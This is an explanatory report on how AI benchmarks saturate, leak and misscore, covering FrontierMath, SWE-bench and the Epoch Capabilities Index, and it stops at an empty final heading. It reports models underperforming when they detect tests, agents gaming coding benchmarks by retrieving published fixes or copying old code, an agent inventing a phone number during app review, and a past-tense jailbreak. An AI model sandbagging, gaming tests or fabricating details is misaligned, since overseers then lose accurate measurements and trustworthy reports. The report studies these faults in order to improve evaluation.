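# Are AI capabilities outpacing measurement and governance? The evidence, and the staged criteria for judging progress toward AGI

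## What it means for measurement to fall behind capability

Developers and governments learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by testing it. Companies report test scores when they release a model, forecasters extrapolate from those scores, and some laws and company policies tie safeguards to them. Many researchers now think that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are improving faster than the tests that measure them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists this as the first finding in its technical chapter. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI, rose by 30 percentage points within a year. Models now reach top scores within months on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years.

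The claim that measurement lags behind capability usually comes with a second claim, that management lags too. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, summarizes the same survey by saying that capabilities are advancing quickly and "our ability to measure and manage them" less quickly. Measurement and management are separate, since a country could have excellent tests and no rules, or strict rules based on poor tests. The case for worry depends on how closely the two are connected.

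### How a frontier model gets its score

The basic measurement tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others require the model to fix a bug in software, and a program checks whether the repaired code works. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best models. It is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data and raise the model's score without improving its ability. Some test makers therefore keep the tasks private, which makes the benchmark a held-out test.

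A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out a multi-step task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools such as a web browser, returns the results to it and runs it as an agent. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models on a benchmark for agents, starts from the problem that if one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another team tests model B with a different one, the gap between the scores may come from the scaffolds.

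Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and computing budget. The budget alone can change the result a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems. Published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, and a million for a problem from FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. The study raised these limits to five million and ten million, and let a model submit up to 999 answers. Scores on both benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budget, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones. An evaluator who keeps the same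 budget from year to year will therefore miss some of the progress in newer models.

The experiment's results call for some caution because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and, in one of the two conditions, the model learned after each attempt whether its answer was right. That feedback helped a good deal on Humanity's Last Exam. An attacker trying to break into a computer would get similar feedback, but someone working on an open question would not. The general lesson still holds, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, puts it bluntly: a capability claim without its elicitation details is only a claim about one testing configuration.

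A score also needs a point of comparison, such as the human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work, the best agent in Stanford HAI's survey scored 66.3%, within six points of the human baseline. Stanford HAI rescales such results so that 100% represents the human baseline and 105% represents a model that does 5% better. The rescaled figure is easy to overinterpret because it compares a model only with the particular people who took the test, on tasks that could be scored in a structured way. Stanford HAI warns that such tasks may not cover what real deployment requires.

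### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Everything so far concerns capability, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines roughly as what a system would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A propensity is what the system tends to do. A model that knows how to guide somebody through developing a biological weapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity.

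Capability and propensity need different kinds of test. Extra ability does no harm on a mathematics problem, but a system can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a formal model of this. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on that model, researchers mark each test item with a lower and an upper limit on some trait, score the system's responses against that interval, and estimate where the system lies on a scale from −3 to +3. The model includes, as a special case, a standard model of ability from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. The first trials covered four traits, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Differences in propensity led to predictable differences in results between systems with similar capabilities.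 This work is new, and most testing of frontier models still concerns capability.

In practice the two are hard to distinguish. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, having a capability, from performance, displaying it successfully, and evaluators only ever see performance. Success on a sound test shows that the system can do the task, but failure could mean that the system lacks the ability, declined to use it, ran out of tokens, or had a bad scaffold. It is therefore much easier to show that a capability is present than that it is absent. Safety assessors often want to show absence by establishing an upper bound, a level that the evidence shows a model's capability does not exceed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability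 or behaviour.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the best-known official account of the problem. World leaders mandated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of this second edition. More than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback but endorsed no policy, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

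Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. Some tests are flawed because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. Better tests can also miss problems. In one study that they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every use. For example, other researchers got around safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

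Policymakers face the same problem in the form of an "evidence dilemma", because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Tests before release are the only kind of evidence available before anyone gets hurt, so their unreliability makes the dilemma worse. In 2025, several companies faced a version of it when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, although they had not shown that the danger was real.

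As evidence, the report has the limits of any synthesis. It draws on research published before December 2025, concentrates on risks at the frontier, where the least is known, and makes no policy recommendations. Parts of it were also out of date by the end of 2026. Bengio and colleagues had listed independent multi-day projects, and mathematics that needs novel insight, among the things AI could not do. They had also cited experts who gave even odds that models would reach 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. AI progressed faster than all of these assessments implied. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who led the project, had anticipated this difficulty in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which explained why the first edition already needed an early update.

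The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and experts, has since reached much the same view. Its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio also co-chairs this panel (United Nations, 2026).

### Five premises

The view that AI capabilities are outpacing both measurement and governance depends on several premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

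**Tests reach their ceiling.** *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists five popular benchmarks or benchmark families for which the original makers or other researchers released successors within two years. One is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The premise would fail if new benchmarks kept distinguishing the best models for years, or if test makers could supply harder versions as fast as models mastered the old ones.

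**Scores do not predict real use.** This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The evidence is mostly individual mismatches, like the warm-sounding models above, which cannot show how common such mismatches are. A study that accurately predicted from benchmark scores how a range of models would perform in actual workplaces would be strong evidence against the premise.

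**Models may behave differently when tested.** According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Recognising a test, called evaluation awareness, does not by itself show that behaviour changes, since a model could recognise a test and act as usual. Matched trials in which models behaved the same whether or not they thought they were being tested would be evidence against such a change.

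**Outsiders lack access.** Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but is not releasing it publicly. There is some evidence against the premise, since Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two versions of its Mythos Preview model to test. The premise would be mostly false if independent testers regularly got unreleased models, with the time and records they needed to check a company's results.

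**Rules depend on test results.** Bengio and colleagues say that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the actions in such frameworks are conditional: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had requested the limit to allow for capability assessments. Some rules instead apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A failure of testing matters less for governance when more of the rules depend on such facts or on reported incidents.

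The practical consequences depend on which premises hold. Harder tests would solve the problem if it were only saturation, but they would not stop a model from deliberately underperforming or make a company disclose its results. If rules did not depend on tests, the gap between measurement and capability would mainly be a problem for science.

### Errors in both directions

When measurement falls behind capability, scores sometimes overstate what systems can do, although people often take the phrase to mean that scores understate it. Kapoor and colleagues give the main reason scores run high, which is that a task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to train on. A model can even improve its score in a way that makes it worse at the job. For example, guessing whenever it is unsure raises a model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes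 it worse at advising doctors.

Scores understate an agent's ability when an unrelated obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, stops it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour a few long, realistic trials in which people may help with such obstacles. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it made up a telephone number for the review process. The trial shows that an agent can do this, but provides very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

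Some estimates of hidden capability are inflated. *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance* (2026) pools 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question cuts the error rate by 54%, and also choosing among repeated runs brings the reduction to 82%. Both reductions depend on an ideal selector that always knows which answer is best, which no user has.

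The same test score can be too high for one user and too low for another, so which error matters more depends on who is using it. A hospital buying a system needs to know how it performs on an average day, which a score from ideal conditions will overstate. Someone assessing the danger of cyberattacks needs to know the best a system can do, because an attacker can try a thousand times and has to succeed only once.

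### Why judge general intelligence in stages

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and Bengio and colleagues define it as a system that performs as well as humans or better on "all or almost all" such tasks.

The word "almost" matters a great deal if AGI means matching people at almost every task, because AI systems are superhuman in some areas and weak in others. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. If AGI requires matching people at every task, the clock result shows that it has not arrived. If it requires almost every task, the answer depends on which tasks are counted, and two people who agree about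 every test result can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

A staged judgment makes that disagreement less important. An assessor can report how well a system performs, over how wide a range of tasks, and what has changed since the last assessment. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and a separate AGI score modelled on human intelligence tests both attempt this. When evidence is incomplete, an assessor can accept that a system has passed one stage and leave the next undecided. But someone still has to choose the stages and decide how much each ability counts, and a saturated or leaked test will be as misleading about a stage as about a yes-or-no judgment.

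## Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Suppose two models take the same 300-question test, and one scores 94% and the other 96%, a gap of six questions. A different set of 300 equally hard questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures this chance variation, and for a score s on n questions it is about √(s(1 − s)/n). Combining the two models' errors gives √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.96 × 0.04)/300), or about 1.8 percentage points, for the difference between them. The gap would have to be about 3.5 points to meet the usual 95% standard, so the test cannot rank the two models. A two-point gap would meet that standard only on a test of about 900 questions.

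The calculation assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated. Records of which questions each model missed can sometimes show which model is better with fewer questions, but leaderboards usually publish only the totals. Errors in the answer key further lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 97%, so a score of 99% probably means that the model was exposed to the answer key.

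### How many benchmarks have reached that point

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mainly from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark is only stagnated, since a new kind of model could still score well above the others. The definition does not depend on human performance, because models that all beat people may still differ from one another.

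The researchers measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then computing e^(−R²). The result is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure is uncertain. The index compares scores only with each other, so it also counts tests on which the leading models all have similarly low scores. The figure also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. They use the square root of the number of questions so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate. A test of 300 questions then counts as about 17. If the best and fifth-best scores on that test were 96% and 94%, its index would be 0.93,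 which is very high. With the full 300 questions, it would be 0.28, which is low. When the researchers tried the full count, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18% stayed in the same category, so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

Twenty-three researchers helped to record 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size, languages, answer format, who wrote the questions and whether the test data are public. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself. The 43% figure is perhaps more striking, since it means that benchmarks often become saturated in less than two years. Larger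 tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Popularity made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for age.

Keeping the test data private did not help either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a real effect. Any effect is probably small, because secrecy stops a model from memorising answers but not from becoming good at the task. A private benchmark is still useful after it saturates, because its high scores are less likely to come from leaked answers.

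Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated models after long exposure. Experts can probably write questions that stay hard for longer. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are also older on average, and a sample of 60 is too small to cleanly separate the effect of authorship from that of age.

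### FrontierMath, from under 2% to 94%

FrontierMath had most of the features that should make a benchmark last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had expert mathematicians write hundreds of original problems and kept nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in 2024, models solved less than 2% of the problems.

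The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*) to 94% by September 2026 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Models also improved on Tier 4, the hardest set. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, according to a report in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). This does not mean that any one model solved all 48 in a single run.

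In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a final count of errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12. Earlier scores therefore come from a test that marked some right answers wrong, and the repair may explain part of the rise in 2026, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Even if a third of the old problems had been impossible to score on, 40.7% on the whole test would correspond to about 61% on the sound problems, still far short of 94%.

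OpenAI's role in FrontierMath also creates a conflict of interest. The company funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The 20 problems that Epoch AI held back are therefore better evidence of how well an OpenAI model performs.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2025 Todd, who writes about AI progress, forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. In an October 2026 review, he compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a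 programming benchmark, Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

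Todd is scoring his own work, and much of his review concerns benchmarks and company revenue, where progress was unusually fast. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A separate group of forecasters also did well on benchmarks over a shorter period. Epoch AI reports that the group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the result, although the group underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Forecasters sometimes predicted scores well, but they did badly when the trend steepened. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

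Todd also blames a misreading of scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Percentages measure progress poorly at both ends of the scale, which is one of the problems a combined index is supposed to solve.

### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

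expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the values together from the published scores, which is possible because some of the same models were tested on different benchmarks. If several models score near 100% on an easy test but range from 20% to 80% on a harder one, the harder test gets a higher D and those models get different values of C. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can then appear on the same scale even if they share no tests. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

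The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. For two models with ECI scores of 162 and 166, the formula predicts 97% and 99% on ARC-AGI, which are nearly impossible to tell apart, and 79% and 84% on WeirdML. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty give a precise reading over a narrow range, while a spread of difficulties covers a wider range with more noise, unless the test maker adds questions.

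The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every score and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper used a different scale, on which GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65. It therefore makes no sense to divide 150 by 130 and say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

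The spacing between models is harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But that property comes from the S-shaped curve the researchers chose for the formula. On a benchmark with no guessing and no faulty questions, this curve makes a rise from 2% to 4% equal to a rise from 10% to about 18%, close to Todd's corrected rule. A curve with a different shape could fit the scores about as well, and it would change the spacing between models while keeping them in roughly the same order. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for judging whether progress has accelerated, although people use it for both.

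A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software benchmarks alone Fable leads 167 to 164.

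The index still depends on a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%, so without new tests the strongest models would eventually score too high to qualify.

### Unsolved problems as a test

One way to find harder questions is to use unsolved problems. They have no complete solution in a model's training data, and solving them is valuable in itself. But it is hard to know how much a success proves, because companies have mostly chosen which successes to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

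OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, and says the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This time, the number of problems OpenAI gave the model was also reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts it at about 4,000, which means the manuscripts report progress on about 9% of them.

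That rate is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and on what counts as progress. Open problems vary enormously, and some are open mainly because few people have tried them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao lists such weaknesses, including unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help, and solutions that may already have existed in part in the literature.

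Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to deal with these weaknesses. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered the most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. Bloom admits that his choice of problems is subjective, but he made it before anyone knew which ones AI would solve.

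Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra initially solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and that four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI, and that many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Solving a quarter of the list within about two months is stronger evidence of ability than the figure of 372, because OpenAI did not choose the list. It does not give a success rate for OpenAI's model, because the outside solutions did not come from attempts under a common budget.

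The requirement to use Lean probably makes the benchmark's scores too low. An OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written proof could cite. Earlier collections of unsolved problems avoided this extra work by asking for an object that a program could check, such as a graph or an algorithm. But Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its own earlier collection have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score on that test is unknown.

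Some mathematicians, including Fields Medal winners, object to the whole practice. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, since a proof can be correct without teaching anyone much. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly warn that a solution to an open problem may contain no significant new idea, and that experts can need a long time to tell. The objection counts against using the number of solved problems to measure how far AI has advanced mathematics, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that AI systems can solve hard problems.

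### The case for simply making harder tests

A sceptic could argue that saturation is good news, because it means models have learned to do what a test measures and now need a harder one. Akhtar and colleagues partly agree, regarding saturation as neutral, and as a sign of real mastery when the test was valid. Researchers also keep introducing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers work such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and the best model scored 12%.

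The reply is right that tests need not run out, but a test can also fail to separate models by being so hard that nearly all of them score zero. Astra solved two of the Erdős problems and the other models solved none. That difference is well within chance, so at its launch the benchmark could not rank the five models any better than a saturated one could. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, it was stagnated. A test is most informative between these extremes, and FrontierMath went from near-zero scores to saturation in about two years.

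Harder tests are also harder to write and more expensive to run. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet 42% of its problems needed repair or removal. Running one model once on the 68 Erdős problems costs about $20,000, and getting smaller standard errors means paying for more problems or more attempts.

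## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to real software, and AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released frontier models. OpenAI, which helped to create it in 2024, also used it as one of several tests for the "medium" level of autonomy risk in its safety policy. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too. Its main complaints were that the answers had leaked and the tests were faulty, though models were also close to saturating the benchmark.

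### How the benchmark works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and selected those that the project had accepted, that fixed a reported problem, and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

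A model gets a problem report and the code from before a human fixed the problem, and must edit the code to fix it. It does not see the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others, typically about 50 per task, already pass and check that the edits have not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, but its code need not resemble the human fix. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

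The tests are a weak point because developers wrote them to check their own repairs, not to judge anyone else's. In one task, the model was given a report that the software ignored a certain setting. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. The new set contained fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed some impossible ones.

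The best score had reached 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. Better scaffolds account for some of the rise in scores on these tests. GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

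- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution could lack. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not mention. For example, one human repair fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
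- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest possible score without leaked answers would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Choosing problems this way was also bound to miss many overly lenient tests, because a model can pass those without solving the problem.

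OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the human fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and its fix from the task's ID alone.

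This evidence shows that the answers had leaked, but not how much the leak raised scores. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but not how much more likely. Narrow tests probably make the effect larger, because a model that has memorized a function name the task doesn't state can pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the answer would fail.

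### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder and less exposed to leaks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs. The 731 public tasks come from code under strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the best models scored about 23% at launch, when most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

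Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement.

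The 80.3% score is suspicious. In about 9% of the public tasks, the main fault the engineers found was that the tests were weak enough to pass an incomplete repair. That leaves about 25% with faults that could make a correct solution fail. If those faults always made correct solutions fail, no model could score above about 75%. Some models must therefore have passed tests that the engineers thought unfair, by guessing the project's conventions or knowing the published answer.

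A smaller check also found serious scoring errors. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had an AI model judge the solutions. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. Independent confirmation would be useful because Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of about 1% or less.

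SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are both still in use. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks. The Center for AI Safety reports SWE-bench Pro scores in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The SWE-bench team has also released ProgramBench, which requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), one of the newest alternatives, addresses several of these faults. Working engineers wrote its 100 new tasks, 76 of which were kept private. Before release, each task's grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also had to classify alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that is not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 46.5%,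 although it was slightly ahead of Astra on Epoch AI's index of software benchmarks. Which model looks better can therefore depend on which current coding test is used.

### Three different faults

Leaked answers, faulty scoring and gaming all distort scores, but they need different remedies. If the answers have leaked, evaluators need new tasks. If the scoring is faulty, new tasks will not help unless the graders improve too. If an agent games the test by satisfying the scorer without doing the task, evaluators have to close off shortcuts and look at how the agent reached its result.

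Scoring errors are common in tests of agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In seven, an agent could pass a task without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. In seven, the scoring could misjudge whether the agent had done the task. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

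One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the right outcome is to leave the records alone. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, slightly better than one based on GPT-4o. Other errors made scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points.

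Zhu and colleagues chose ten benchmarks that were popular and open to inspection, so the sample is not random. But companies cite popular benchmarks, so scoring errors in them can do more damage than errors in obscure ones.

AI models also game coding tests. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the published fix. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked to move a program to a new technology could pass ordinary tests by copying the old code. The researchers therefore added a check that the move had taken place.

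### How to detect contamination

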